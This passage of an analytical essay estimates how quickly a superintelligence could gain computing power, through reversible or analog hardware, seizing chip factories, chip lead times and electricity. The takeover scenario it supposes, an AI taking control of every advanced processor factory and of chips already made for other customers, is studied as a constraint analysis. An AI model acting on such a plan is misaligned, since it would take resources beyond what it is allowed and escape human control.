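Reversible computers have the highest theoretical potential. Michael Frank, one of the few people who work on them, said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank January 22 2020* (2020) that the closest existing examples were simple devices such as oscillators. He thought the transition to reversible computing might take decades even after researchers had solved the fundamental problems. According to *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, Cannell objects that reversible computers would be larger and slower, and that errors would build up because the machine does not routinely erase them.

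Cooling a conventional computer does not get around Landauer's limit. The limit falls with temperature, so at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, erasing a bit releases only about a quarter as much heat as at 300 kelvin. But even a perfect refrigerator needs 2.9 joules of work to move each joule of heat from 77 to 300 kelvin, which exactly cancels the saving. Any gain from superconducting circuits would have to come from their better wires.

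Dettmers's readers also suggested analog chips as an alternative, and one predicted that memristors, components that store a value as electrical resistance, would be orders of magnitude more efficient. Yudkowsky expects the most from molecular machinery, while Cannell calls it a "pipe dream" and argues that living cells already do such work about as efficiently as physics allows. A superintelligence might develop any of these much faster than people would, but it would still have to build prototypes, find out why they failed and set up production, and do the early work on ordinary chips.

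### Building more ordinary chips

A superintelligence could also order more of the chips that factories can already make. Each chip needs three scarce inputs: processor dies from the most advanced factories, high-bandwidth memory (stacks of fast memory chips), and advanced packaging, which joins the dies and the memory into one unit.

Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor dies. The rest of the dies went into phones, computers and other products. An AI that took over every advanced processor factory could make about eight times as many dies for AI. But it could turn very few of the extra dies into finished chips, because taking all the remaining memory and packaging would increase the supply for AI chips by only about 11%. Thorstad's general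 point that one slow process can hold up a whole system fits this case well.

The AI could try to design chips that need neither input. Cerebras's wafer-sized chip already keeps its data in memory on the chip. In 2025 about 2.9 million advanced wafers went to other uses. If factories had turned all of them into chips like Cerebras's, with 44 gigabytes each, the world would have had almost no new phones that year, and the chips together would have had only as much memory as 1.6 million H100s. They could have run small models extremely fast, but they would not have relieved the shortage of memory for large ones.

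Factories can expand quickly when demand is strong. Advanced packaging capacity grew from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, and sales of high-bandwidth memory nearly doubled in 2025. But factories make the processor dies about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships, and package them about 8 weeks before. Even an AI with first claim on every production line would therefore wait about four months for the first chips it ordered, and then for somebody to install them. It could get chips sooner only by taking those already in production for other customers.

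Electricity may take the longest to add. Doubling the mid-2026 stock of chips would require up to 40 gigawatts more power, if the new chips and their data centres used as much as earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* estimates that a network of American data centres could get between 2 and 45 gigawatts for training. To get more, a developer would have to pay for new power stations and plan them three to five years in advance.
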